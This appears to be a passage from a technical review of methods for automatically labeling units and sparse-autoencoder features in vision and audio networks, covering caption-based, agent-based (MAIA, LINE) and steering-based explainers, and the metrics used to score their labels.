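where *s* is the average similarity, according to CLIP, between the candidate's images and the exemplars. A candidate in first place with a similarity of 0.6 scores 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so it loses to one in second place with a similarity of 0.9, which scores 2.7. The similarity keeps the program from choosing a label whose images excite the unit but look nothing like the exemplars.

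Crowdworkers looked at ten strongly activating images for each of 800 units in a ResNet-50 and rated the unit's labels from 1 to 5. Labels from Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect, 3.21 for MILAN and 3.14 for Network Dissection. Workers also chose the Describe-and-Dissect label as the best 51 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat favors Describe-and-Dissect, because it had selected the ten images, while the other methods had based their labels on different ones.

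Most of the quality comes from the captions and the summary. In a smaller test, the average rating was 3.84 when Bai and colleagues took the first candidate and 3.97 when they used the generated images to choose one. In the network's first layer, choosing this way made no difference, perhaps because the candidates for simple features are similar.

A fluent summary can still be irrelevant to what the network does. When Bai and colleagues labeled a classifier of satellite images, 42 percent of the units in one layer got labels about fishing. Removing all of these units didn't change the accuracy for any class. The probing dataset included ordinary photographs as well as satellite images, so these units may respond to fishing scenes but stay inactive on the images the classifier normally processes. Removing the 30 percent of units with labels about pink or purple cut accuracy from 95 to 24 percent.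 Bai and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on these colors, but they don't report the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen units from that layer.

### A larger model labels a smaller one

Captions lose information before the language model can compare the images. If BLIP describes five pictures as birds on branches, GPT-3.5 cannot determine that the feature was active only on the branches. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* by giving the pictures directly to the explainer.

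The researchers studied LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a model that answers questions about images, and used LLaVA-OV-72B, which has nine times as many parameters, as the explainer. A sparse autoencoder split the activations of one layer into 131,072 directions. For each direction, the researchers took the five images with the highest average activation, out of 46,684, and blacked out everything but the most active patches. The explainer had to describe what the visible regions had in common. If it found no meaningful pattern, or only a few scattered spots, it was told to reply "Unable to produce descriptions". MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, by contrast, always return a label.

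Zhang and colleagues tested each label by having a segmentation program outline what the label described in the same five images. They then measured the overlap between the outline and the active region as intersection over union (IoU). Across 5,000 features, the average IoU was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen images. Two regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.20 share a third of their area. Labels for materials scored highest, at 0.39, and labels for colors scored lowest, at 0.10. The researchers report that some labels with a low IoU still described the active region correctly, so errors in the outlines may explain part of the low scores.

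In a more direct check, GPT-4o judged whether labels were consistent with the highlighted regions and accepted 89 percent of 600. Human experts accepted 75 percent of a sample of 60, which suggests that the model accepts labels more readily than people do.

All of these checks use the five strongest images and no negatives. They can reveal that a label describes the wrong part of the picture, but not that it fits only the strongest images, as "snow" does for neuron 136.

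The labels also describe only a feature's response to images, although the same layer of the model processes text too. Zhang and colleagues found a feature that responded to pictures of chairs, but when they amplified it, the model produced a story about a chairman. Five pictures of chairs can't show that the feature is also related to the word "chair".

### How many images, and how extreme?

*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing and arranging the images, using computer-generated faces, microscope images of tissue from head and neck cancers, and satellite images of Europe. The units were SAE directions from vision models, computed from the single list of numbers that summarizes a whole image. These units have no activation map, so there was no region to mark. GPT-4.1 was the main explainer.

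For each label, the researchers selected up to 100 new images that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. GPT-4.1 decided whether the label applied to each image. The researchers then computed F1, which combines precision (the share of the images GPT-4.1 accepted that activate the feature) with recall (the share of the activating images that it accepted). Random guessing would give an F1 of 50 percent.

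Increasing the number of examples from 1 to 24 raised F1 on all three collections, from 48.2 to 60.9 percent on faces, from 64.3 to 68.1 on tissue and from 63.4 to 69.7 on satellite images. With one example, the labels for faces were no better than guesses, probably because two faces differ in too many ways for one comparison to single out a beard or a hat. Most of the improvement on faces came with the first eight examples, which raised F1 to 59.3 percent.

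Putting all the activating images in one grid and all the negatives in another worked best for faces, but sending each picture separately was better by about 2 points for tissue and satellite images. Meissen and colleagues suggest that grids suit faces because the eyes and mouth are always in roughly the same place, which makes them easy to compare.

They also varied how strongly the examples activated the feature. For every row of the table except the last, they drew images at random from those above a certain percentile of the feature's active range. For the last row, they used only the images with the highest activations.

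| Examples drawn from | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 10th percentile | 59.3% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Above the 40th percentile | 61.2% | 69.9% | 70.8% |
| Above the 50th percentile | 62.0% | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| Above the 80th percentile | 65.0% | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| Above the 90th percentile | 64.9% | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| The most extreme images | 64.1% | 63.6% | 65.0% |

In the face collection, strong activations produced better labels, and even the most extreme images produced good ones. In the other two collections, the most extreme images produced the worst labels in the table, about 6 points below the best setting.

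One tissue feature responds to hypochromasia, where tissue takes up less stain than usual. Meissen and colleagues point out that such a feature may activate most strongly on empty slides. This is consistent, since empty slides have very little stain, but on their own they give an explainer no evidence that the feature concerns stained tissue. The faces came from a controlled 3D model and contain few such oddities. The images that activate a feature most strongly also tend to resemble one another, which makes it harder to tell which shared property the feature responds to.

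Part of the pattern arises because the test counts an image as activating if the feature is active at all, so a label has to fit weak activations as well as strong ones. The result therefore supports the advice to look below the top of the activation range, at least for collections of real images.

### Which negatives help?

The simplest negatives are random images that don't activate the feature, but an ideal negative would differ from an exemplar only in that feature. Meissen and colleagues tried to find or make ideal negatives.

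Each attempt started from the list of numbers, *z*, that the vision model computes for an image. They moved it along the feature's direction, *v*, until the activation reached a chosen value, *a\**:

z\* = z + (a\* − a(z)) v / ‖v‖²

where a(z) is the original activation. Dividing by the squared length of *v* makes the new activation come out at exactly *a\**. The result describes an imaginary image that is like the original except for the feature. The researchers then either looked for the real image closest to *z\** or had a diffusion model turn *z\** into a picture. For the generated version, they made a pair from each starting image, one with high activation and one with low.

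| Negatives | Faces | Faces, labeled by Qwen3-VL | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 52.9% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random images | 65.9% | 66.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Closest real images | 59.7% | 59.0% | 63.4% | 61.8% |
| Generated counterfactuals | 67.2% | 64.7% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Generated pairs gave the best labels for faces when GPT-4.1 was the explainer. With Qwen3-VL, a small open-weights model, random images worked better even for faces. On tissue and satellite images, generated pairs were worse than no negatives at all. Meissen and colleagues attribute this to the kind of feature involved. A program can remove the glasses from a face and leave the rest unchanged, but it isn't clear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water. Training the generator for a new collection also took about three and a half days on four high-end GPUs.

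The poor results for the closest real images are more surprising. A near miss, like the snowy field for a unit that responds to ski slopes, should be more informative than a random image. Meissen and colleagues conclude that real images differing only in the feature are rare, so the closest ones probably differed in other ways that misled the explainer. Another possible reason is that some of the negatives contained what the feature responds to, since the search, as they define it, doesn't exclude images that activate the feature.

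Random negatives are therefore the safest choice. In every column they did better than no negatives, although the 0.6-point gain on tissue is too small to distinguish from noise.

### Labels for attributes with known names

F1 is useful for judging labels only if correct labels score highly. To check this, Meissen and colleagues used 14 attributes of the generated faces, such as eyeglasses, beards and Santa hats, whose presence in each image they already knew. They trained a simple detector for each attribute, treated it as a unit with an unknown meaning and ran the same procedure. The true names scored 88.2 percent on average, compared with 85.2 percent for labels made with random negatives and 87.5 percent for labels made with generated pairs.

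Many of the labels made with random negatives were right, including "Wearing a face mask", "closed eyes" and "Baldness". But the detector for red lipstick got the label "Dark/Black Lipstick", and the one for dark hair got "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". One or two bad labels like these could account for the whole 3-point average difference from the true names, because that difference adds up to 42 points over the 14 attributes.

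The researchers also calculate how well a wrong label can score. If the right label would score φ, and the thing the wrong label describes accompanies the real feature with probability *c* (and the other way round), the wrong label scores about

c × φ

Suppose a feature responds to branches, and the label "branches" would score 0.95. If 90 percent of the images with branches also have birds, and 90 percent of those with birds have branches, then "bird" scores about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. That is as high as the average label's score in the test with known attributes. The detection test can't show that a label is wrong when it names something that almost always appears with what the feature responds to, and new images from the same collection don't help.

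GPT-4.1 both wrote and tested many of these labels, so its test results might be biased toward its own way of describing things. It also tested the labels written by Qwen3-VL, and with random negatives those scored 66.9 percent, compared with 65.9 percent for its own, which is some evidence against such a bias.

Features that an SAE finds on its own are much harder to label than known attributes. Of the 512 face features, 281 scored below 75 percent with both random and generated negatives. The label "Eyeglasses" scored 98 percent, but "Neutral or Negative Facial Expressions" scored 45 percent. A low score could mean that the explainer gave a poor label or that the feature has no simple description. Poor labels caused some of the low scores, since taking the better of the two methods' labels for each feature raised the average to 72.1 percent, about 5 points above the better method alone.

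### Heatmaps for features that lack an activation map

Marking the active region is harder when a feature belongs to the part of a multimodal model that processes language. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) studied such features that respond to spatial relations, such as one object facing another. They trained their SAEs on activations from the words of a question about an image, so the SAEs don't directly show where in the image a feature is active.

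The researchers made heatmaps from attention heads, which are components that bring information from some positions in the input to others. A head's attention pattern shows which patches of the image it draws on. The researchers estimated which heads contribute most to each feature and laid the patterns of those heads over the image. GPT-4o-mini then received up to five examples, each with its text, and completed the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". Finally, the researchers ran a detection test on new examples.

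Adding the heatmaps typically raised F1 by about 0.2, which Naghashyar and colleagues call an early result. In a follow-up, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) repeat the figure and use the labels only as a qualitative check.

The gain may also overstate how much the labels improved. In the version with heatmaps, the model judging the labels received heatmaps too, so the test may have become easier. The examples also included their text, and the negatives were random questions about images, so for a label like "facing direction relations", the judge could sometimes answer from the text alone.

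### Naming units that respond to sound

In *AND* (Audio Network Dissection), Wu, Lin and Weng (2024) adapted the caption-and-summary approach to networks that classify sounds. One model captions every clip, and a language model summarizes what the most activating clips have in common. The program then deletes any point that also appears in the summary for the least activating clips. To choose from a fixed list, it compares the captions with the names of 50 sound classes. This identified 100, 76 and 58 percent of the class outputs of three networks, while matching sounds to words directly with CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, identified 96, 74 and 46 percent. Hidden units were harder to assess because crowdworkers struggled to describe what a group of clips shared. Wu and colleagues therefore rated 120 units themselves and gave the summaries an average of 3.49 out of 5, which is weaker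 evidence than a rating from outsiders. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that audio models can't yet describe SAE features as reliably as language models do for text. *AR&D* (2026) nevertheless captions and summarizes clips to name SAE features in a language model that accepts audio. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer gets one-second clips with the relevant moment near the middle, along with contrasting clips from unrelated features, and must name an acoustic, phonetic or prosodic property (one of rhythm and intonation). The short clips reduce the chance that the label describes the wrong sound.

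## Does it help if the explainer can test its own guesses?

An explainer that receives a fixed set of images has to choose among all the labels that fit them. Suppose that every exemplar for a unit shows a dog on a lawn. "Dog" and "grass" fit equally well. The photographs show what was present when the unit was active, not what made it active, so the evidence for either label is only a correlation. More photographs from the same collection won't settle the question if dogs and grass always appear together. Random negatives won't settle it either, since a picture of a bus, for example, contains neither.

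An intervention changes one thing and measures the result. Here, two extra pictures would be enough. The table gives invented activations for four units:

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Dog on concrete | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Grass without a dog | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Unit A responds to dogs and unit B to grass. Unit C responds to either one, and more strongly to both, while unit D responds only when both are present. In a collection where dogs and grass appear only together, all four units could have the same example images.

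A program can get the missing pictures by generating them from a prompt or editing a photograph, and then measure how the unit responds. It can also do without pictures and steer the unit instead, measuring how the rest of the model changes, but this answers a different question.

Bai and colleagues used generated images to choose among five finished labels. Newer methods use the result of each test to come up with the next guess.

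### An agent that writes its own experiments

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, introduced MAIA, to their knowledge the first multimodal agent with tools for interpreting networks. An agent is a language model that can run other programs and use their results to choose its next step. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. GPT-4V receives a task, such as describing one unit of an image classifier, and writes a short Python program. The system runs the program and returns the resulting images and activations, and GPT-4V then writes another program or a final label. Its programs can call functions that:

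- find the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most
- generate pictures from prompts with Stable Diffusion
- edit a picture according to a written instruction
- measure the unit's activation on any picture and highlight the active region
- have a fresh copy of GPT-4V describe or summarize pictures
- keep a log of the results

The fresh copy has no record of the earlier experiments, which is meant to limit confirmation bias. MAIA usually starts with the exemplars and then tests its ideas on new pictures. For one unit, it compared a bow tie on a pet with a bow tie on a child. For another, it added antelope horns to a horse.

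Nobody knows the correct label for most real units, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial units. Each is a program that detects a given concept in a picture and returns its confidence as the activation. Some respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, or to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. When crowdworkers chose which of two labels was closer to the true description, they preferred MAIA's to MILAN's 73 percent of the time. Human experts with the same tools labeled a quarter of the units, and the crowdworkers preferred MAIA's labels to the experts' 53 percent of the time.

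The comparison with the experts is more informative than the one with MILAN, because GPT-4V is far more capable than MILAN's captioner and might have beaten it without running any experiments. But matching the experts on these artificial units doesn't guarantee matching them on real ones, because the artificial units respond only to simple concepts that a detection program can already find.

To test whether the experiments helped, the researchers removed some of MAIA's tools. Its labels were somewhat less accurate on average when it had only exemplars or only generated images. Replacing Stable Diffusion with a better image generator, DALL-E 3, improved the labels. Image quality may therefore limit MAIA more than its ability to design experiments does.

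Another test came close to the dog-and-grass problem. Rott Shaham and colleagues took a classifier of four dog breeds whose training pictures paired each breed with a particular background. The test pictures changed the pairings. MAIA ran experiments on 50 informative units and selected 22 that seemed to respond to a single breed regardless of the background. The researchers then fitted a new classifier to these units, using the original, biased pictures:

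| Units used | Accuracy on the test pictures |
|---|---|
| All 512, original classifier | 73.1% |
| 22 chosen statistically from biased pictures | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |
| 22 chosen statistically from balanced pictures | 86.5% |

MAIA had no balanced pictures, in which breed and background vary independently, but its experiments provided most of the benefit of having them. This is good evidence that an agent can separate an object from its surroundings, at least when someone has told it which confusion to look for.

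MAIA needs a person to catch its mistakes, which Rott Shaham and colleagues say include confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from small samples. An agent that suspects "dog" could generate five dogs, measure five high activations and stop without checking whether an empty lawn also produces one. Making the agent test rival explanations might help. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* does this for language-model features and reports better labels than those written in a single pass.

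### What the experiments cost

Oikarinen and colleagues ran MAIA for their own comparison, replacing GPT-4V with the newer GPT-4o. Labeling 100 units cost about $65 for a ResNet-50 and $116 for a vision transformer. Both figures include second attempts, because the first run produced no label for about 10 of the ResNet's units and 20 of the transformer's. At 65 cents each, labeling the 7,680 directions in one of the SAEs that Colin and colleagues studied would cost about $5,000. Despite the expense, MAIA had no clear advantage in the human study, where it came third of five methods, almost level with the two below it.

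Oikarinen and colleagues had first tried three free, open models with 7 to 19 billion parameters. These failed to write working code, lost track of the images when the prompt was long, and accepted only one image at a time. OpenMAIA, which Lopez Camuñas, Li and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2025, is a version of the agent based on open-source models. It still selects exemplars and generates and edits images, so the main change is who can run it and how much it costs.

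Other successors changed how the agent works. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) lets the agent write code in several blocks and reuse results from earlier experiments, which MAIA's original format didn't allow. *AnyBottle* (2026) runs a compact version on local models and tells the agent to conclude after 25 rounds. Its instructions recommend only one to three prompts or edits at a time, which saves space in the model's limited memory but makes it easier to draw a conclusion from very few pictures.

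### Ten rounds with a scoreboard

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, object that MAIA and OpenMAIA are complex systems that are themselves hard to interpret. In their own method, the language model only proposes concepts, and a fixed program does everything else. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and never receives an image. LINE takes seven steps:

1. Measure the unit's activation on 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.
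2. Start a scoreboard with the five class names that score highest and five random ones, all rescored on generated pictures.
3. Give the scoreboard to the language model, which proposes a new concept of one to three words.
4. Generate five pictures of the concept, with varied camera angles and lighting.
5. Add the concept to the scoreboard, using the unit's average activation on the five pictures as its score.
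6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been ten rounds.
7. Have the language model summarize the top three concepts in a more general one, score that too, and return the concept with the highest score.

The researchers traced the process for neuron 1255 of a ResNet-50 that classifies places. These are some of the concepts it tested:

| Round | Concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | pool table | 0.88 |
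| Start | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

The language model first guessed that a pool table and gym equipment might have "flat surface" in common, but that concept failed. "Weightlifting" then scored far higher than anything in the starting list, and after that the model kept to concepts involving bars and weights. Three of the ten rounds repeated concepts already on the scoreboard. The model didn't test pool tables any further, although the unit may respond to those as well.

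The team tested the labels with CoSy's AUC score, which measures how well a unit's activations distinguish between pictures generated from its label and random photographs. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE averaged 0.97, compared with 0.88 for INVERT, the next best method. The team also used Oikarinen and Weng's test, which correlates a unit's real activations with those SigLIP predicts from the label. LINE averaged only 0.081 on this test, though that was still the highest of the four methods. The AUC can be high when the correlation is low because it doesn't account for the other things that activate the unit.

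On average, 25 percent of the winning labels came from the language model rather than the list of class names, and for one network the share was 44 percent. When the researchers cut the list to a tenth of its size, the language model's share rose to as much as 58 percent and the AUC fell by at most 0.06, so the loop can make up for many missing words.

Whether the loop makes the labels better depends on the measure. These are averages over six networks:

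| Version of LINE | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Best class name, without the loop | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Ten rounds and a summary | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| The same, with a different image generator | 0.93 | 0.046 |
| Top three concepts joined with "and" | 0.96 | 0.072 |

The ten rounds clearly raised the AUC but hardly changed the correlation. On three of the six networks, the starting class name had a higher correlation than the final concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to guiding the search by average activation, which can be high for a concept that excites the unit strongly but covers only part of what the unit responds to. Keeping three concepts instead of one raised the correlation by about half, which suggests that the single labels were too narrow.

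LINE labeled one ResNet-50 unit with the Bouvier des Flandres, a shaggy herding dog, and the label had an AUC of 0.99. But the label left out a second concept, "organ", that an experiment had already found. Pictures of the Bouvier gave an average activation of 2.25, and pictures for the class name "organ" gave 2.16. The summary, "dog breed", scored only 0.17.

### When the generated picture is wrong

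An image generator asked for a dog may add a lawn, just as it may add branches to a bird. A unit that detects grass would then respond to the images, and the test would wrongly favor the label "dog". Asking for a dog on concrete avoids this, provided someone checks that the images contain no grass. The test can also wrongly reject a label if the generator draws it badly. "Weighted axis" may have scored low because it was too unclear for the generator to draw.

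An image generator can also favor labels that suit its style. LINE and the CoSy test both use Stable Diffusion XL, so Zaigrajew and colleagues repeated the search with another generator, FLUX. LINE's average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, still well above the best competing method's 0.84, so sharing a generator explains a small part of its lead. The correlation test, which uses only real photographs, is less favorable to LINE. LINE averaged 0.047 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.041, and Describe-and-Dissect did better on both networks trained on places.

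Zaigrajew and colleagues tested labels by using an image editor to remove the named object from real photographs, which keeps most of the scene natural. One unit's activation fell to nearly zero when the editor removed a volcano, and another's did when it removed a steam train. For other units, the editor left the object in place or altered something unrelated. It also sometimes changed the image's resolution, which may lower an activation by itself. A fair test would therefore need a control, such as removing a different object of similar size from the same photograph.

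Rott Shaham and colleagues had similar trouble and told MAIA to replace things instead of removing them, for example by swapping a bow tie for a plain shirt. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect problems with medical and satellite images, for which good generators may not exist. Meissen and colleagues did get poor results from generated pairs on tissue and satellite images.

### Asking a language model what a feature looks like

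Steering needs no pictures of dogs or lawns. In the blank-image method that led from the bird to the branches, Ferrando and colleagues added one SAE direction to the activations in a middle layer of the vision encoder, the part of a multimodal model that processes images:

h′ⱼ = hⱼ + αd

where hⱼ is the column of activations at patch j, d is the direction and α is the strength. They added the same amount at every patch and chose α by trying values on 500 features. The rest of the encoder then ran as usual, and the language model had to describe the "highlighted element" in one sentence. This takes a single pass through the model and no collection of photographs.

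They also tried a hybrid that adds the direction while the model processes the feature's top five photographs, so that the two kinds of evidence combine inside the model before it writes anything. The table compares the methods on the encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3. The overlap is the same kind of IoU score that Zhang and colleagues used, and the AUC compares generated pictures with random photographs, as in CoSy.

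| What the language model receives | Overlap, Gemma 3 | AUC, Gemma 3 | AUC, InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image, steered | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top images, inactive patches hidden | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| Top images with heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top images, inactive patches hidden, steered | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.823 |
| Top images with heatmaps, steered | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.833 |

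Steering a blank image did as well as using the top images on overlap for Gemma 3, but had a lower AUC on both encoders. The hybrid had the highest AUC and takes about as much computation as using the top images alone, because most of the computation goes into finding those images.

The steered descriptions depend on the feature. When Ferrando and colleagues instead added random directions of the same length, the AUC for Gemma 3 fell to 0.439, slightly below chance. Pictures generated from those descriptions barely activated the features.

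Steering is also useful for checking labels made from top images. These labels scored higher on the generated pictures when they were similar in meaning to the steered description of the same feature. A researcher could therefore inspect by hand the labels on which the two methods disagree.

Some of these disagreements are about whether a feature represents an animal or the background, as in the example of the dog and the grass. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which the two methods' overlap scores differed most. With InternVL3 and heatmaps, top images led to an animal label for 125 features that steering had described as background. Hiding the inactive patches reduced this number to 19, while adding steering to the heatmaps reduced it only to 117. Hiding patches was therefore far more effective against this particular error, although on Gemma 3 the resulting labels had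 a lower AUC overall.

### What steering measures

A steered description is output-side evidence. It shows how a direction affects the language model's output, which may differ from what activates the direction. The added signal passes through the remaining layers of the encoder and then through the language model, and any of these can change the description. Suppose a direction is active on grass, but the language model has learned to associate it with dogs. Steering would then produce "dog", which correctly describes the direction's effect but not what activates it.

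The generated pictures check the labels in the other direction, from the label to an image and then to the feature. An AUC of 0.675 means that steered labels predict what excites a feature better than chance, but not reliably. The score doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from a real difference between what excites a feature and what effect the feature has. Some of it may come from the odd input, since no photograph activates one direction equally at every patch of a white background. In a later layer of Gemma 3's encoder, closer to the language model, the AUC for steering rose to 0.773, close to the 0.782 for top images with the inactive patches hidden.

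Ferrando and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and compared Gemma 3 language models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Steered labels improved with each increase in size, which suggests that some labels are poor because the language model is weak rather than because the feature is uninterpretable.

Larger models can also describe things that aren't there. Given the blank image without any steering, the two smaller models described plain white space, but the largest described a stylized bird in flight. So if that model describes a bird when steered, the description is weak evidence about the feature until a researcher has compared it with the unsteered answer and tested it on real photographs of birds.

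## How is a label scored, and which scores can be trusted?

The same labels can score very well on one metric and poorly on another. LINE's labels, for example, had an almost perfect average AUC but a very low correlation with the units' activations. Other papers report overlap with the active region, F1 or crowdworkers' ratings from 1 to 5. To interpret any of these scores, readers need to know which kinds of wrong label would also score highly.

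Oikarinen and colleagues fit the scores from 19 earlier studies into one framework, NeuronEval. Every evaluation uses a metric to compute a single number from two lists: the unit's activations, aₖ, and values that mark where the label applies, cₜ. Evaluations differ in their metric, their probing dataset and the source of cₜ, which may be human annotators, an image-text model or an image generator. They also differ in whether each list entry stands for a whole image, a pixel or a word.

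### Turning two lists into a number

Several metrics need yes-or-no answers about whether an image activates the unit and whether it fits the label. Researchers usually count the unit as active on the small share of images that activate it most, such as the top 5 percent, and count the label as fitting an image if the image's value in cₜ is at least 0.5. Let B be the number of images that both activate the unit and fit the label, U the number that only activate the unit, and L the number that only fit the label.

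| Metric | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | B / (B + U) | Share of activating images that fit the label |
| Precision | B / (B + L) | Share of images fitting the label that activate the unit |
| IoU | B / (B + U + L) | Overlap between the two groups |
| F1 | 2B / (2B + U + L) | Harmonic mean of recall and precision |

Recall here means the share of activating images that fit the label. Some papers treat the label as the ground truth and the unit as a detector for it, which swaps the meanings of recall and precision. F1 and IoU rank labels in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

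Correlation uses the activations themselves and needs no cutoff:

correlation = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐ σ_c)

where n is the number of images, ā and c̄ are the averages of the two lists, and σₐ and σ_c are their standard deviations. The result is high when the images that fit the label are the ones that activate the unit most. Even a correct label may score less than 1. Suppose a label fits 100 images out of 10,000, and half of the 100 produce an activation of 10 and the other half an activation of 2. If all other images produce 0, the correlation is about 0.83, because a yes-or-no label can't predict the difference between 10 and 2.

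AUC compares pairs made up of one activating image and one other image:

AUC = (W + T/2) / P

P is the number of pairs, W is the number in which the activating image has the higher value in cₜ, and T is the number of ties. INVERT and CoSy use an AUC that reverses the roles of activation and label, comparing the activations of images that fit the label with those of images that don't. Oikarinen and colleagues call this version inverse AUC. The two versions have opposite weaknesses.

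### A unit that responds to pets

The framework's main example is a probing dataset of six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit activates on pets, so its list is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The list for the label "dog" is 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. Two of the three images that activate the unit are dogs, so the label's recall is 2/3. Both dog images activate the unit, so the label's precision is 1.

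| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" is too broad but has perfect recall, while "dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have perfect precision. Only "pet" has a perfect IoU. AUC, which isn't part of the original example, also ranks "pet" clearly first, but that is because half of the images activate the unit.

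### Why AUC fails for rare features

Most units are active on a much smaller share of images. In the SAEs Colin and colleagues studied, the average direction was active at about 0.5 percent of patches.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a unit's activation is always 1 or 0, and that it is 1 for 100 out of 10,000 images. One label fits exactly those 100 images, a second fits them and 100 more, and a third fits only 50 of the original 100.

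| Metric | Exact label | Too broad (100 extra) | Too narrow (50 missing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.995 | 0.75 |
| Inverse AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.997 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

Half of the images that the broad label fits don't activate the feature, but the label's AUC is almost perfect. Pairing each of the 100 activating images with each of the 9,900 others gives 990,000 pairs. In 980,000 of them, the label fits the activating image but not the other one, so these pairs count in full. The label fits both images in the other 10,000 pairs, which are ties and count half. The AUC is therefore 985,000 / 990,000, or about 0.995.

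For a label that fits all the activating images and some others, the AUC is

1 − L / (2 × number of images that don't activate the unit)

Suppose 100 of 10,000 images activate a unit, and a label fits those 100 images and 100 others. Precision compares the 100 mistakes with the 200 images that fit the label, whereas AUC compares them with the 9,900 images that don't activate the unit. Even a label that fits 900 extra images, and so is wrong nine times out of ten, has an AUC of 0.95. Accuracy, the share of all images for which the label correctly predicts whether the unit activates, can also be high for a poor label because nearly every image neither activates the unit nor fits the label.

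### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two kinds of error into sanity tests for metrics. Both tests start with a label that describes the unit well. The missing-labels test sets each entry of cₜ to zero with probability one half, which makes the label too narrow. The extra-labels test marks randomly chosen images as fitting the label until about twice as many fit, which makes the label too broad. A sound metric should give the altered label a lower score.

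The researchers rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001. They ran the tests on units from image classifiers and language models, and on simulated units that matched their labels perfectly and were active on between 0.01 and 49.9 percent of inputs. To pass, a metric's score had to fall more than 90 percent of the time in both tests, for real and simulated units alike. The table gives some of the results for real units:

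| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
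| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |

Of the 18 metrics, only the first five in the table passed. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which a program plots by gradually lowering the threshold at which a value in cₜ counts as fitting the label and recording precision and recall at each step. Two of the other metrics were borderline. A relative of CLIP-Dissect's matching function passed with some settings and not with others. The inverse version of AUPRC failed only for simulated units that were active on about half of all inputs.

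Random extra labels may seem unrealistic, since someone who labels a dog unit too broadly would write "animal". A second round of tests on ImageNet therefore used real broader and narrower categories. Most results were similar, and correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU again did well.

Several scores used for earlier results failed. The inverse AUC of INVERT and CoSy can be almost perfect for a label that is too narrow, as some of LINE's labels seem to have been. The average activation on images that fit the label, a measure used with MAIA, can also be almost perfect for such a label, because a random half of the right images has about the same average as all of them. Tests with generated images usually rely on these scores because nobody checks which comparison photographs also fit the label, so cₜ has missing labels from the start.

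### Ratings of the top images

The most common human test is to show raters the images that activate a unit most and ask whether a label fits them. The share that fits is B / (B + U), which is recall. The calculation uses no other images, so "animal" scores as well as "pet" for the pets unit. When raters give marks out of 5, as they did for CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, they may mark down a vague label, but they still see no images that could show it is too broad. The test is popular partly because it requires judgments about only a handful of images, while the metrics that passed need the whole of cₜ or a carefully corrected sample.

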